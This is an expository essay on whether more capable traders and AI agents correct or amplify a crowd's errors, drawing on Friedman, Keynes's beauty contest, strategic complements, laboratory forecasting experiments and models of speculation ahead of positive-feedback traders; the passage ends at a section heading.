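# Why more capable agents may amplify rather than correct collective errors

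## The case that clever participants correct a crowd's mistakes

A collective error occurs when a group's collective answer (a market price, an average forecast, a majority vote) is wrong. Economists have long argued that capable participants shrink such errors, because anyone who sees that the crowd is wrong can profit by betting against it, and the bet moves the collective answer toward the truth. They have developed this argument most fully for financial markets, which have also supplied much of the evidence against it, since well-informed traders sometimes earn more by joining a mistaken crowd and leaving early than by opposing it.

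AI systems now forecast, trade and give advice in the same crowds as people, and their abilities are rising fast. Whether more capable AI agents correct those crowds' mistakes or amplify and profit from them depends heavily on which is better rewarded, and the people who design markets, contests and AI systems have some control over that.

Many crowds need no correcting. Suppose 100 people estimate the length of a bridge, and each is typically off by 10 metres. If their errors are independent, so that one person's overestimate has no bearing on the next person's, the errors mostly cancel and the average typically misses by about 1 metre. Now suppose that all 100 worked from the same faulty map, which makes the bridge 10 metres too long. The average keeps the whole 10 metres, and would keep them with 10,000 people. More participants of the same kind cannot remove a shared error. Someone with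 a better map can, provided that person has a reason to use it openly. (A group of capable agents who all own the same wrong map is no help either, which matters a good deal for AI models.)

### Value, mispricing and the short seller

The fundamental value of an asset is what its future payments are worth today. Investors value a distant payment less than cash today, so a share that pays 5 dollars a year forever is worth 100 dollars to someone who could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere. A mispricing is a gap between the price and that value. Some writers call any such gap a "bubble", as the university teaching page *Information, Bubbles, and the Efficient Markets Hypothesis* does, but here the word means a large and lasting overpricing.

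Economists usually attribute mispricings to noise traders, people who trade on something other than good information about value. *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1987) describes them as acting on false signals from stockbrokers, chart-readers or consultants, or as being overconfident. Some have a partly sensible reason for trading. They think a tip may be good, and that if it is worthless in a market that prices everything correctly, they lose nothing on average by acting on it and only take on some extra risk.

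Suppose noise traders bid the 100-dollar share up to 130. An arbitrageur is an informed trader who could profit from the gap. She owns no shares, so she sells short, which means she borrows a share, sells it for 130 dollars and promises to return one later. If the price falls back to 100 within the year, she buys a share at that price, returns it and keeps the 30-dollar difference, minus a borrowing fee and the 5-dollar dividend she owes the lender. Her sale also puts one more share on offer, which lowers the price a little, and enough sales like hers would push it back to 100.

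She can also lose money even if she is right about the value. If the price climbs to 160 first, she is 30 dollars down, and her broker will want more cash as security. If she doesn't have it, she has to buy back at 160, which pushes the price further from value.

Textbook arbitrage avoids the danger because the arbitrageur buys an asset where it is cheap and simultaneously sells the same asset, or a near twin, where it is expensive. In theory this takes no capital and carries no risk. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue that almost all real arbitrage takes capital and that most of it is risky. In their example, two identical contracts on German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the London contract and sells the Frankfurt one puts down 6,500 marks in deposits and collects 5,000 when the prices meet. If the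 Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, he has to find another 5,000 marks or abandon a sound trade at a loss. He faces this risk even though the two contracts are identical, and a whole sector of overpriced shares generally has no identical asset to pair it with.

### Friedman's argument

The classic case for the arbitrageur comes from Milton Friedman's 1953 essay "The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates". Tavlas (2024) recounts in *The Antagonists* that Friedman was answering the economist Ragnar Nurkse, who had concluded from the floating French franc of 1922 to 1926 that speculators destabilize exchange rates. Friedman replied that to call speculation destabilizing is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money".

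He argues that speculators who push a low price lower have to sell when it is low, and those who push a high price higher have to buy when it is high, so both lose money. Speculators who do the reverse make money, and their trades raise low prices and reduce high ones. Those who destabilize prices run out of money and drop out, so the speculators who remain, and who control most of the money, steady the market.

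Friedman thought the speculators had been right about the franc because they had foreseen forces that were already pushing most European currencies down against the dollar. Tavlas points out that Friedman's essay contains no data, so the argument rests on logic alone. It is also more modest than its reputation suggests, since Friedman expected floating currencies to overshoot and undershoot repeatedly before reaching their final level.

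Friedman's logic became one of the supports of the efficient-markets view, which the economist Eugene Fama developed in the 1960s. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, give Fama's 1970 definition: a market is efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Shiller puts the idea as an equation,

P(t) = E(t)[P*(t)],

where P(t) is the price of a share today, P*(t) is the present value of the dividends that it will in fact go on to pay, and E(t) is the best forecast of that value from everything anyone knows today. The price can turn out wrong, but nobody could have known in which direction.

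Competition is supposed to keep prices in line with the available information. If a signal shows that an asset will be worth more than its price, traders compete to buy it, and the price rises until trading on the signal is no longer profitable. In Friedman's selection argument, people who trade on anything else lose money and eventually leave the market. Shleifer and Vishny note that Fama implicitly assumes a vast number of tiny arbitrageurs, each risking so little on any one mispricing that neither capital nor risk holds them back. In practice, arbitrageurs are a fairly small number of specialists who mostly manage other people's money.

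### The hidden assumption

Friedman's argument assumes that speculators profit by moving the price toward value. But a "low" price can mean one below what the asset is worth or one below what somebody will pay next month, and a speculator needs only the second to profit. Someone who buys a share worth 100 dollars at 110 and sells it at 130 helps push the price further above value and still earns 20 dollars, while the buyer at 130 takes the loss.

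Friedman acknowledged, in a passage that De Long and colleagues quote, that professionals might profit while "a changing body of amateurs regularly lost larger sums". He presumed that the opposite was more likely. But if amateurs do keep losing, selection never finishes removing them from the market, because new ones replace those who have lost their money.

All of this depends on resale. An owner who had to keep a share forever would earn only its dividends, so overpaying would always reduce their return. Owners of most financial assets can sell them, so they also gain or lose the difference between the purchase price and the selling price, which depends on other people's opinions. Inoua and Smith find in *Re-tradable Assets, Speculation, and Economic Instability* that market instability is strongly associated with goods that buyers can resell.

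In *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, Hart and Kreps (1986) challenge the first step of Friedman's argument. They argue that speculators buy when a price rise is likely, whether or not the price is low. Earlier counterexamples relied on either a few powerful speculators or irrational customers. Hart and Kreps built one in which everyone is rational, competitive and equally well informed.

Their market is for a storable crop, and 100 fresh units arrive each period. Demand is nearly always ordinary, and the price is then 10 dollars. In one period out of a hundred, demand is enormous and the price is 1,000 dollars. A warning sign always comes one period before the enormous demand, but nine out of ten warnings are false alarms. Speculators can store up to 50 units, but two of every five stored units spoil.

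When the sign appears at a time of ordinary demand, speculators pay 50 dollars for five units and get three back. They have a 10 percent chance of selling those three for 3,000 dollars, so their expected revenue is over 320 dollars and buying is well worth it. Their buying does not raise the current price. Usually the sign proves false, and if no new sign has appeared, they sell the 30 surviving units. With 130 units on sale, the price drops to 9 dollars, lower than it would ever fall without speculators. This happens in about 8 percent of periods, while the 1,000-dollar spikes stay just as high as before.

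Hart and Kreps admit that they chose their numbers to produce the result, and they claim only that profitable speculation can destabilize prices. That is enough to refute Friedman's inference that speculators who make money must stabilize prices. But it doesn't show clever traders worsening a crowd's mistake, because nobody in their market is mistaken about anything. Consumers in that market even end up better off by the standard measure, so a steadier price isn't necessarily a better outcome.

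Friedman's first step depends a good deal on whether speculators expect the price to recover while they still hold the position. In Ljungqvist's *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, if a shock to the growth of a country's money supply is short-lived, speculators buy the weakened currency because they expect it to recover, and the exchange rate steadies as Friedman said. If the shock persists, they sell weak currencies and buy strong ones, and the exchange rate swings more.

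The selection step can also fail. De Long and colleagues model two assets that pay the same fixed dividend for ever. One always costs 1. The other is in limited supply, and noise traders all misjudge its future price by the same random amount, which changes from period to period. Because they share the error, it moves the price instead of averaging out. Sophisticated investors know that the dividends are identical, but they also know that they will have to sell later, perhaps when noise traders have become pessimistic, so they hold the second asset only at a discount. Optimistic noise traders buy more of it and can earn a higher average return as compensation for a risk that noise traders themselves created. They are worse off than they believe, because they have taken on more risk than they would if they judged the price correctly, but a market that selects on wealth may still favour them.

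### Knowing the truth and knowing the crowd

A capable agent, in a market or any other crowd, is better than the typical participant at estimating the truth or at predicting what others will do. These are two different skills, and Friedman's argument works well only for the first.

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes distinguished "enterprise", which is forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life, from "speculation", which is forecasting the psychology of the market. He observed that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months. By the same reasoning, a buyer who expects a price of 30 in three months can sensibly pay 25 for something worth 20.

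Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average choice. Sensible entrants ignore their own taste and try to guess what the others will pick, while the others do the same. Similarly, *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, 2010) says that a bubble can look irrational as a whole even though every purchase in it was reasonable.

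Keynes thought that competition among professionals would tend to reward predicting the crowd's behavior. Judging long-run value is harder and pays off later, and the investor needs enough money to withstand losses in the meantime. An investor who manages funds for a committee also looks rash whenever he disagrees with the crowd.

*Bubbles for Fama* (2019) gives some modern support to the idea that profiting from a boom depends on timing. The study covered American industries from 1926 to 2014 and international sectors from 1985 to 2014, and found that a steep rise in prices did not on average lead to unusually low returns afterwards. This supports Fama's view and suggests that shorting every boom is a poor strategy. However, a steep rise did make a crash much more likely, and features such as volatility and trading volume helped to predict which booms would crash, well enough for an investor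 to earn superior returns by timing the exit.

In the earlier example, a share worth 100 dollars trades at 130. An agent that knows only the share's value sells, while one that only reads the crowd, and expects a price of 150 next month, buys. An agent with both skills knows the share is worth 100 but may buy anyway. Economists call this riding a bubble, which means knowingly trading with the crowd while planning to get out before the mistake comes to light. Knowing that an agent is better at valuing the share is therefore not enough to predict whether it will buy or sell.

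### Three outcomes and three baselines

Three things can happen when capable agents join a mistaken crowd, and arguments often go wrong because people confuse them. Suppose a share would trade at 130 without the capable agents, who know it is worth 100.

*Correction* means that the collective error is smaller with the capable agents present than without them. Correction is *full* if they act on their beliefs until the price reaches their estimate, here 100, and *weak* if the error shrinks by less, leaving the price at, say, 120. *Amplification* means that the error is larger with them present, as it would be at a price of 145.

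We should expect informed traders who are merely cautious to correct prices weakly. According to *Investor Psychology and Asset Pricing*, prices reflect a weighted average of rational and irrational beliefs, and both groups move the price so long as both can bear substantial risk. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, likewise distinguish traders who bet against an overpriced share too timidly from traders who buy it. The timid traders leave part of the error in place but still reduce it, while the buyers make it worse. The two markets look alike from outside because both have clever traders and a wrong price.

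To tell them apart, one has to say what the market with capable agents is being compared to, and there are at least three candidates. Say that the price with them present is 120, because they buy into the boom but less eagerly than ordinary traders would. The verdict then depends on the comparison:

| Baseline | Price in the baseline | Verdict on a price of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| The capable agents are absent, along with their money | 115 | Amplification |
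| Ordinary traders take their place | 130 | Correction |
| The capable agents act fully on their own estimate of value | 100 | They leave 20 dollars of error that they could have removed |

All three verdicts are true, and the right baseline depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to admit a new kind of trader should compare the market with and without that trader. Stein does this in a model where opening a futures market brings new speculators into an existing commodity market and can destabilize its prices. A firm about to replace its human traders with AI agents needs to know what the humans would have done in the agents' place. Someone choosing how to reward the agents should compare what they do with what they would have done if honesty had been rewarded. Experimenters can run the same laboratory market under each of these conditions, but nobody can rerun a real boom without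 its hedge funds. Evidence that experts bought into a boom therefore shows which side they took, but not how high the price would have gone without them.

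## When it pays to copy mistaken people and when it pays to oppose them

An agent who knows what a share is worth, and also what the crowd will do with it, still has to decide whether to go along or go against. That depends on how other people's actions change the payoff from her own. Actions are *strategic complements* if more of an action by others makes an agent want to do more of it too, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes her want to do less. Firms that compete on price often face complements, because a firm whose rivals cut their prices usually has reason to cut its own. A commuter choosing between two roads faces substitutes, since the road that everybody else takes is the slow one. (If all the commuters switch at once they jam the other road instead, and a later section describes AI agents that do much the same.)

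In asset markets, one person's purchase may give another a reason to sell or a reason to buy, as Fehr and Tyran (2005) point out in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*. An investor who wants a share for its dividends gets a worse deal as others bid up the price, so their buying is a reason for her to sell. If she plans to resell the share next month, their enthusiasm is a reason to buy, because they may pay more for it then.

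### Who has more influence on the result

*Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1985) and *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) model economies in which some people form expectations well and others badly. Haltiwanger and Waldman found that under complements, the naive people have a disproportionately large effect on the outcome. Fehr and Tyran explain that rational people then have an incentive to partly mimic the irrational ones, which magnifies the irrational ones' influence. Under substitutes, rational people offset the mistake, and a minority of them may be enough to produce the result economists would predict if everyone were rational.

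A made-up example gives an idea of the sizes involved. The right answer is 0, and naive agents all choose e, so e is their error. A share s of the agents are sophisticated, which here means that they know the right answer and also know what everyone else will do. The best action for any agent is b times the average action, A. A positive b means complements and a negative b means substitutes. The naive agents contribute (1 − s)e to the average and the sophisticated ones contribute s times bA, so

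A = (1 − s)e + sbA, which gives A = (1 − s)e / (1 − bs).

Suppose half the agents are sophisticated and the other half make an error of e. If b is 0.8, so that it pays to copy others, the sophisticated agents go two thirds of the way towards the mistake, and the average error across all agents is 0.83e. If b is −0.8, so that it pays to oppose others, they choose numbers on the opposite side of the truth from the mistake, and the average error is 0.36e. If they ignored the others and acted on the truth, the average error would be 0.5e.

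| Share of sophisticated agents | Error under substitutes (b = −0.8) | Error if they act on the truth | Error under complements (b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83e | 0.90e | 0.98e |
| 50% | 0.36e | 0.50e | 0.83e |
| 75% | 0.16e | 0.25e | 0.63e |
| 90% | 0.06e | 0.10e | 0.36e |

Under complements, 90 percent of agents must be sophisticated to bring the error down to the level that 50 percent achieve under substitutes. But the error shrinks in every column as the share of sophisticated agents rises, and the formula implies that this holds for any b below 1. Complements on their own therefore produce weak correction, and amplification requires something else as well.

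The example also separates estimating the truth from predicting the crowd. An agent who knew only the right answer would choose 0 for any b. If half the population knows the right answer, teaching that half to predict the crowd too raises the error from 0.5e to 0.83e under complements and lowers it to 0.36e under substitutes. Aromí (2012), in *Saving Decisions Under Bounded and Heterogeneous Sophistication*, makes a similar distinction between "fundamental" and "strategic" sophistication in a model of household saving, where sophisticated households do not offset the distortions that naive households cause.

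### The beauty contest

Keynes's newspaper contest pays only for matching the average choice, so b equals 1. Clever entrants copy the naive entrants' mistake in full. As long as a few naive entrants remain, the average error stays at exactly e, however many clever entrants there are.

Economists have turned the contest into a number game, whose history Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008) review in *Positive Expectations Feedback Experiments and Number Guessing Games*. Each player typically picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. In theory the answer is 0, the only number everyone can choose without anyone wishing they had chosen differently (a Nash equilibrium). But someone who plays 0 against ordinary people will usually lose. If the others choose at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others have all worked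 that out, the best guess is 22, and so on.

In 1995, Rosemarie Nagel reported the first of these experiments, which she ran with groups of 15 to 18 people. Almost all the opening guesses reflected zero to three steps of this reasoning. Robert Slonim later mixed experienced players with beginners, and the experienced ones won more often while choosing numbers further from the equilibrium. They had learned how far from 0 the beginners would guess, and staying near those guesses helped them win.

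### Prices that were slow to fall

Fehr and Tyran studied complements using money illusion, the mistake of confusing an amount of money with what it will buy. They cite a questionnaire by Shafir, Tversky and Diamond about two graduates on the same starting salary. Ann gets a 2 percent raise when there is no inflation, and Barbara gets 5 percent when inflation is 4 percent. Ann is better off, yet 64 percent of respondents thought Barbara would be happier.

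People also expect others to have money illusion. In a survey of Swedish personnel managers, 95 percent thought their workers would find a 5 percent pay cut unacceptable if there was no inflation. Only half thought workers would find a 5 percent raise unacceptable with 10 percent inflation, though this reduces what their pay will buy by nearly as much. So even a manager who doesn't have the illusion has a reason to take it into account when setting wages.

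In an experiment Fehr and Tyran first published in 2001, people in groups of four played firms, each choosing a price between 1 and 30. Every player had a table showing her payoff for each combination of her own price and the average price of the other three. Once she had guessed that average, she could easily choose her best price by finding the highest payoff in the matching column. Her best price generally rose with the others' prices, so the prices were complements.

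After 20 periods the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds and handed out new payoff tables. The average equilibrium price fell from 18 to 6, but everyone's real payoff in equilibrium stayed the same, so no player had to lose by the change. Some groups had tables of real payoffs and others had tables of nominal payoffs. The experimenters calculated the nominal payoffs by multiplying each real payoff by the average price of the other players, so a real payoff of 40 might appear as 600 before the cut and 200 after it. Multiplying the payoffs this way changed the size of the numbers but not which price was best.

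Before the cut, both kinds of group settled quickly at the equilibrium. Afterwards, the groups with real tables adjusted fairly fast, but those with nominal tables took a long time to lower their prices, even though everybody knew the cut was coming. Fehr and Tyran had designed the game so that individual money illusion would be small. But a player who suspects that the other three will be reluctant to give up their big numbers does best to keep her own price high, and the others then have to take her high price into account. Prices can therefore stay high even if nobody in the group is confused, as long as each player thinks somebody else might be.

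The collective mistake was much larger than the individual ones, but it would count as amplification only if the group did worse with its clear-headed members than without them.

Bomfim (2000), in *Heterogeneous Forecasts and Aggregate Dynamics*, got a similar result in a computer model of a whole economy. Each producer in the model makes more when the others do, which economists call complementarity. Some producers forecast by a simple rule of thumb, and the rest forecast correctly, taking into account what the rule users will do. Even a small minority of rule users made booms and slumps last longer than their numbers or the underlying shocks would warrant. This result required fairly strong complementarity, and published estimates of its strength in real economies ranged from 0.1 to 0.49, with some higher still. Bomfim also had no good estimate of how many people forecast by rules of thumb,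 so his result doesn't establish how much they prolong booms and slumps in practice.

### Why complements make mistakes cheaper

Fehr and Tyran add a second effect, which is hard to reconcile with Friedman's selection argument. Under complements, when irrational firms set a high price, rational firms set a fairly high one too, so the irrational firms are close to the best choice and lose little by their mistake. Under substitutes, rational firms respond with a low price, which leaves the irrational firms far from the best choice and costs them much more. If people make fewer mistakes when mistakes are expensive, there will be more mistakes under complements than under substitutes.

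In the earlier example, with half the agents sophisticated, a naive agent is 0.33e from her best action when b is 0.8 (complements) and 1.29e from it when b is −0.8 (substitutes). If the loss grows with the square of the distance, as it roughly does in many economic models, the loss from the same mistake is about 15 times as large under substitutes. Friedman relied on losses to drive out people who get things wrong, but under complements the losses may be too small to do that, or even for those people to learn much from them. Fehr and Tyran doubt that selection works at all outside finance, because a shopper or a worker with inconsistent preferences does not go bankrupt and leave the market.

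### Two markets that differed by a minus sign

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared complements with substitutes directly. They had already described the experiment in detail in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004). They divided 78 people in Amsterdam, mostly students, into 13 groups of six. In each of 50 periods, every participant forecast the next price, and the experimenters paid up to half a euro for an accurate forecast. A computer worked out the actual price from the group's average forecast, using one of two formulas that the participants never saw:

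- negative feedback (six groups): price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + a little noise
- positive feedback (seven groups): price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + a little noise

The negative version models a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price plant more and so bring the price down. The positive version models a share market, where investors who expect a high price buy and push it up. The fundamental price in both is 60, the only forecast that comes true, apart from the noise, if everybody makes it.

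Under negative feedback, prices jumped about at first and then settled close to 60, mostly within ten periods. Under positive feedback, Hommes (2013) reports in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, participants coordinated on the wrong price, around 30, within two or three periods. The price then swung slowly around 60, and in two of the seven groups it was unclear whether it would ever settle there.

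The formulas show why participants under positive feedback had little reason to change their forecasts. If the average forecast is 50, the negative formula gives a price of about 69.5, so the typical forecaster is wrong by nearly 20 and notices. The positive formula gives 50.5. That price is almost 10 below the true value, but the typical forecast is off by only half a unit and earns nearly the full payment. Actual earnings were close to the maximum in both kinds of market, although participants under positive feedback earned them largely by agreeing with each other, rather than by finding the right price as those under negative feedback did.

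Hommes and Mikhail Anufriev modelled this as a competition between four simple forecasting rules, in which people switch to whichever has done better lately. Under negative feedback, a cautious rule called adaptive expectations wins, and the price settles. Under positive feedback, trend-following rules win because prices that follow the forecasts produce trends, and these rules then make the swings larger. The simulated prices track those from the laboratory well. Successful rules spread in both cases, as in Friedman's argument, but under positive feedback the successful forecasters are those who predict each other well.

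In *Individual expectations, limited rationality and aggregate outcomes*, Bao, Hommes and colleagues (2012) made the task harder by changing the fundamental price suddenly and without warning. In markets with negative feedback, prices still reached the new value quickly.

### How strong the pull has to be

In the slides *Discussion of "Price Stability and Volatility in Markets"*, Kirchkamp asked whether the Amsterdam results depend on the number 20/21, and whether the experimenters had in effect punished errors differently in the two kinds of market. They had, because when a whole group is off by the same amount, each member's forecasting error is 41 times larger under negative feedback than under positive. This difference follows from the formulas and would be hard to remove without also removing the feedback, so it looks more like an example of Fehr and Tyran's cheap mistakes than a flaw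 in the design. But it does mean that the size of b matters as well as its sign.

The guessing game confirms that. It also has complements, with b at 2/3, yet people who play it repeatedly usually get close to the equilibrium within four or five rounds. Sonnemans and Tuinstra ran new versions of both experiments to find out which difference between them explained the different results, and concluded that the strength of the feedback was essential. If everyone just expects the last result to repeat, a shared error shrinks by a third each round when b is 2/3. After five rounds, only 13 percent of it remains, compared with 78 percent when b is 20/21.

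The value 20/21 comes from the textbook model behind the experiment, in which a buyer pays for next period's dividend plus next period's resale price, both discounted at the interest rate r. Each extra dollar of expected resale price therefore adds 1/(1 + r) dollars to today's price, which is 20/21 when r is 5 percent. Over a day or a week, the interest rate is tiny and b is very nearly 1, so people who trade often are close to Keynes's newspaper contest. An investor who buys for decades of dividends is much further from it. Sonnemans and Tuinstra similarly suggest that the positive-feedback experiments describe highly speculative markets, and that the guessing game better describes markets where investors care more about dividends.

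None of these groups contained participants whom the experimenters had picked for knowing the truth. A related experiment by Hommes and colleagues, which Sonnemans and Tuinstra describe, came closer. In some of its positive-feedback markets, the experimenters added robot traders that always predicted the fundamental price and traded more heavily the further the price strayed from it. These markets behaved in much the same way as those without robots. The robots had the first skill and none of the second, and they traded on the truth as hard as anyone could ask, so a limited number of honest experts may not be enough to break up a wrong consensus that pays its members well. (Researchers have also put AI models into forecasting markets like these, and a later section reports what happened.)

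The same reasoning applies beyond prices. Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, argue that whether a minority determines how the whole group behaves depends on incentives. A few selfish people can ruin cooperation if their behaviour gives the generous majority a reason to copy them, as when members stop paying into a shared fund because they see others taking from it without contributing. A generous minority can do the reverse if it gives selfish people a reason to cooperate. Similarly, Camerer and Fehr argue that people who reason many steps ahead may either mimic those who barely reason at all or cancel out their effect. The number of clever people in a group is therefore a fairly poor guide to how well the group will do.

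### What it would take to make the error larger

In the made-up example, sophisticated agents can push the average error above e in two ways. The first requires b to exceed 1, so that agents do best by going further than the crowd. If b is 1.2 and half the agents are sophisticated, they choose 1.5e and the average error rises to 1.25e. This cannot happen in the textbook share market, where b is 1/(1 + r), which is below 1 whenever the interest rate r is positive.

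Sophisticated agents can also leave the group worse off if the naive agents react to them. The example holds the naive agents' error fixed at e whatever the sophisticated agents do, but real amateurs watch prices, and some buy because a price has gone up. Under complements, with b at 0.8 and half the agents sophisticated, the naive agents' error has to grow by only 20 percent before the group is worse off than it would have been without any sophisticated agents. It would have to double if the sophisticated agents simply acted on the truth, and nearly triple under substitutes. Sophisticated agents correct so little of the error under complements that a modest reaction from the amateurs can cancel the correction, and a trader who can predict that reaction may find it profitable to set it off.

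## Buying ahead of predictable followers

*Positive-feedback traders* buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Some expect the trend to continue. Others have little choice, like the short seller whose broker makes her buy back at 160 dollars, or an investor with a stop-loss order, which triggers a sale if the price drops to a set level. Anyone who can predict what these traders will do can trade before them.

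De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989) model this in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*. They argue that rational speculators may profit if they "jump on the bandwagon early", and that this early buying can prompt feedback traders to buy. Adding speculators can then make the price less accurate.

### Who trades, and when

Arnold and Brunner, in *Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders*, restate the model with three groups of traders. Suppose everyone starts out believing that a share is worth 100 dollars, and good news then adds f dollars to its value. Here f is 10, so the true value is 110. Events run as follows:

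- **Date 0.** Nobody has heard the news, and the price is 100.
- **Date 1.** The speculators learn the news, and they know it is correct.
- **Date 2.** The passive investors learn it too. This is the last chance to trade.
- **Date 3.** The share pays 110 on average, give or take an amount that nobody could have foreseen.

Passive investors buy when the price is below what they think the share is worth, and sell short when it is above. At date 2 the speculators do the same. Together the two groups want α shares for every dollar the price is below their estimate. The size of α depends on how much they dislike risk and how uncertain the final payment is. That uncertainty keeps them from taking unlimited positions at date 2.

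Feedback traders ignore value. At date 2 they buy β shares for every dollar the price rose between date 0 and date 1. Shares in the original model are purely bets between traders, so for every share one trader holds, another is short one share.

### From 110 to 120

Without speculators, nothing happens at date 1 because nobody has heard the news. At date 2 the passive investors hear it and the price goes to 110, which is correct. The feedback traders look back at date 1, see no rise and buy nothing.

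Now add the speculators. Let x be the amount by which the price rises at date 1. The feedback traders will want βx shares at date 2, and the other two groups will sell short that many only if the price is above 110. The price rise from date 0 to date 2 is therefore

f + (β/α)x.

With α at 1 and β at 0.5, this is 10 + 0.5x. If the price doesn't move at date 1, it will be 110 at date 2, so a speculator who buys at 100 makes 10 dollars. If other speculators have already pushed the price to 110, it will be 115 at date 2, and buying still makes 5 dollars. A speculator who cared only about value would stop at 110. One who can predict the feedback traders keeps buying until there is nothing left to gain, which happens when the prices at the two dates are equal:

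x = f + (β/α)x, which gives x = αf / (α − β).

The price therefore rises by 20 dollars on news worth 10. The model requires α to be larger than β, and the price rise grows quickly as β approaches α. It is about 11 dollars when β is 0.1 and 100 dollars when β is 0.9.

The same equations give prices for a market whose speculators learn the news early but trade only on value. If speculators make up half of the traders who care about value, the prices are:

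| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speculators | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Speculators who trade only on value | 105 | 112.50 | 110 |
| Speculators who also predict the feedback traders | 120 | 120 | 110 |

Even the honest speculators cause a small error at date 2, because their buying starts a small trend. Speculators who also predict the trend make that error four times as large.

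This is amplification in the strict sense, since the date-2 price is right without the speculators and 10 dollars too high with them. The model replaces missing speculators with passive investors, but prices would be the same without the replacements. The case is less clear at date 1, when the price is 10 dollars too low without speculators and 10 dollars too high with them. If β were only 0.2, speculators would make the date-1 price much more accurate and the date-2 price slightly less accurate.

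### Who pays

Friedman argued that speculators who destabilize prices must buy high and sell low. In this model, the feedback traders do that instead. They buy 10 shares at 120 dollars each that will pay 110 on average, so together they lose 100 dollars on average. The speculators and passive investors, who sold those shares short, gain that amount.

The speculators' profit comes from short selling at date 2, which earns the slower passive investors just as much per head. Buying early and selling to latecomers adds nothing, because competition among the speculators has already pushed the price to 120 at date 1. Early buying would be profitable in itself only for a speculator who bought before the others had driven up the price.

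The model covers a single episode, so it doesn't show whether feedback traders would eventually run out of money, as Friedman's selection argument requires. Even if they did, a "changing body of amateurs", which Friedman himself described, would be enough for speculators to keep profiting by buying ahead of them.

The number of speculators doesn't affect the price, as long as there are some. They know the date-2 price for certain, so each will buy any quantity at date 1 to profit from a gap between the two prices. If speculators were only 1 percent of the traders who care about value, they would have to buy nearly 20 shares in total, twice what they would buy if they made up half. Real speculators would probably run out of credit before buying that much.

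Arnold and Brunner point out that prices would be the same if the passive investors were less naive and inferred good news from the price jump at date 1, because they would then behave just like speculators.

### One more day of trading

Timing matters much more. In *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, Arnold and Brunner (2012) add one more trading date before the share pays out and assume that feedback traders respond only to the latest price change they have seen, which reverses the result.

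Without speculators, the passive investors hear the news at date 2 and the price goes to 110. The feedback traders now have time to see that rise and push the price to 115 at date 3. With speculators, the price goes to 110 at date 1 and stays there. Feedback traders still want 5 shares at date 2, but the speculators know the price will still be 110 at date 3, so they can sell short without risk and have no reason to charge extra. By date 3 the latest price change is zero, so the feedback traders sell their shares at 110. The speculators have removed an error of 5 dollars, and nobody has lost money on average.

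The original result therefore depends on an assumption about timing. In De Long and colleagues' model, passive investors learn the news on the last trading date, so without speculators there is never a rise for feedback traders to follow. Arnold and Brunner find that if there are more trading dates, and feedback traders respond equally to every past rise, the price overshoots even without speculators. It climbs to 110, 115, 117.50 and so on towards 120, and adding speculators only makes it reach 120 immediately.

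When speculators are present, the size of the overreaction to a single piece of news depends only on how strongly feedback traders on the last trading date respond to the price rise on the day the news arrived. If they no longer respond to that rise, there is no overreaction. If they spread a total response of 0.5 evenly over the last five price changes, their response to each change, β, is only 0.1, and the price rises by 11 dollars instead of 20.

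Arnold and Brunner conclude that the model explains long booms, such as the dot-com boom of the 1990s, poorly. Speculators who saw that boom coming years ahead would have raised prices immediately, so for the model to explain it, feedback traders would have to still be reacting to that rise years later. This seems right, and it limits the model to episodes in which informed traders are only a little ahead of the crowd. But the speculators in their analysis know exactly when trading will end and how the feedback traders will behave until then. Traders in a real boom don't know when it will end, so they can't work backwards from the last day as these speculators do.

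When the model includes a second piece of news, the price may overreact to the first, underreact to it or even fall on good news, because speculators may sell short to hedge their later positions. In one of Arnold and Brunner's examples, the price reacts moderately when speculators are rare or very common, and violently when their share is near a value in between. Adding capable traders to a market could therefore make its price reactions more extreme before making them more moderate.

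Hart and Kreps had used a model of a crop market to show that speculation can destabilize prices even if everyone is rational. A few years later, they studied the role of foresight, asking whether speculators ever push the price below the lowest level it would reach without them. Speculators who can foresee all future demand never do. Neither do those who know nothing about it, provided that demand in each period is independent of the last. But for any limited number of periods that speculators can see ahead, Hart and Kreps could construct a market in which they do. The speculators store the crop because they expect strong demand just after the periods they can foresee, and they dump their stocks when it fails to appear. In a given market, enough foresight removes nearly all of this effect, but a little more foresight may make it worse.

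### Is 120 the wrong price?

Arnold and Brunner also question whether the price of 120 is a mistake. Following the economists Mark Loewenstein and Gregory Willard, they suggest that the extra 10 dollars is fair payment for risk. Someone has to sell short the shares that feedback traders want, and short sellers lose money if the final payment is unexpectedly high. In the published version, *The economics of rational speculation in the presence of positive feedback trading* (2015), they see "little scope" for saying that the price departs from fundamental value.

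They call the question "semantic", which is fair. The short sellers bear a risk, but in the original model they bear it only because the speculators set off the feedback traders' demand. On either description, someone who buys at $120 gets back $110 on average, so a person who reads the price as an estimate of the final payment will overestimate it by $10.

### Predicting the crowd without knowing the value

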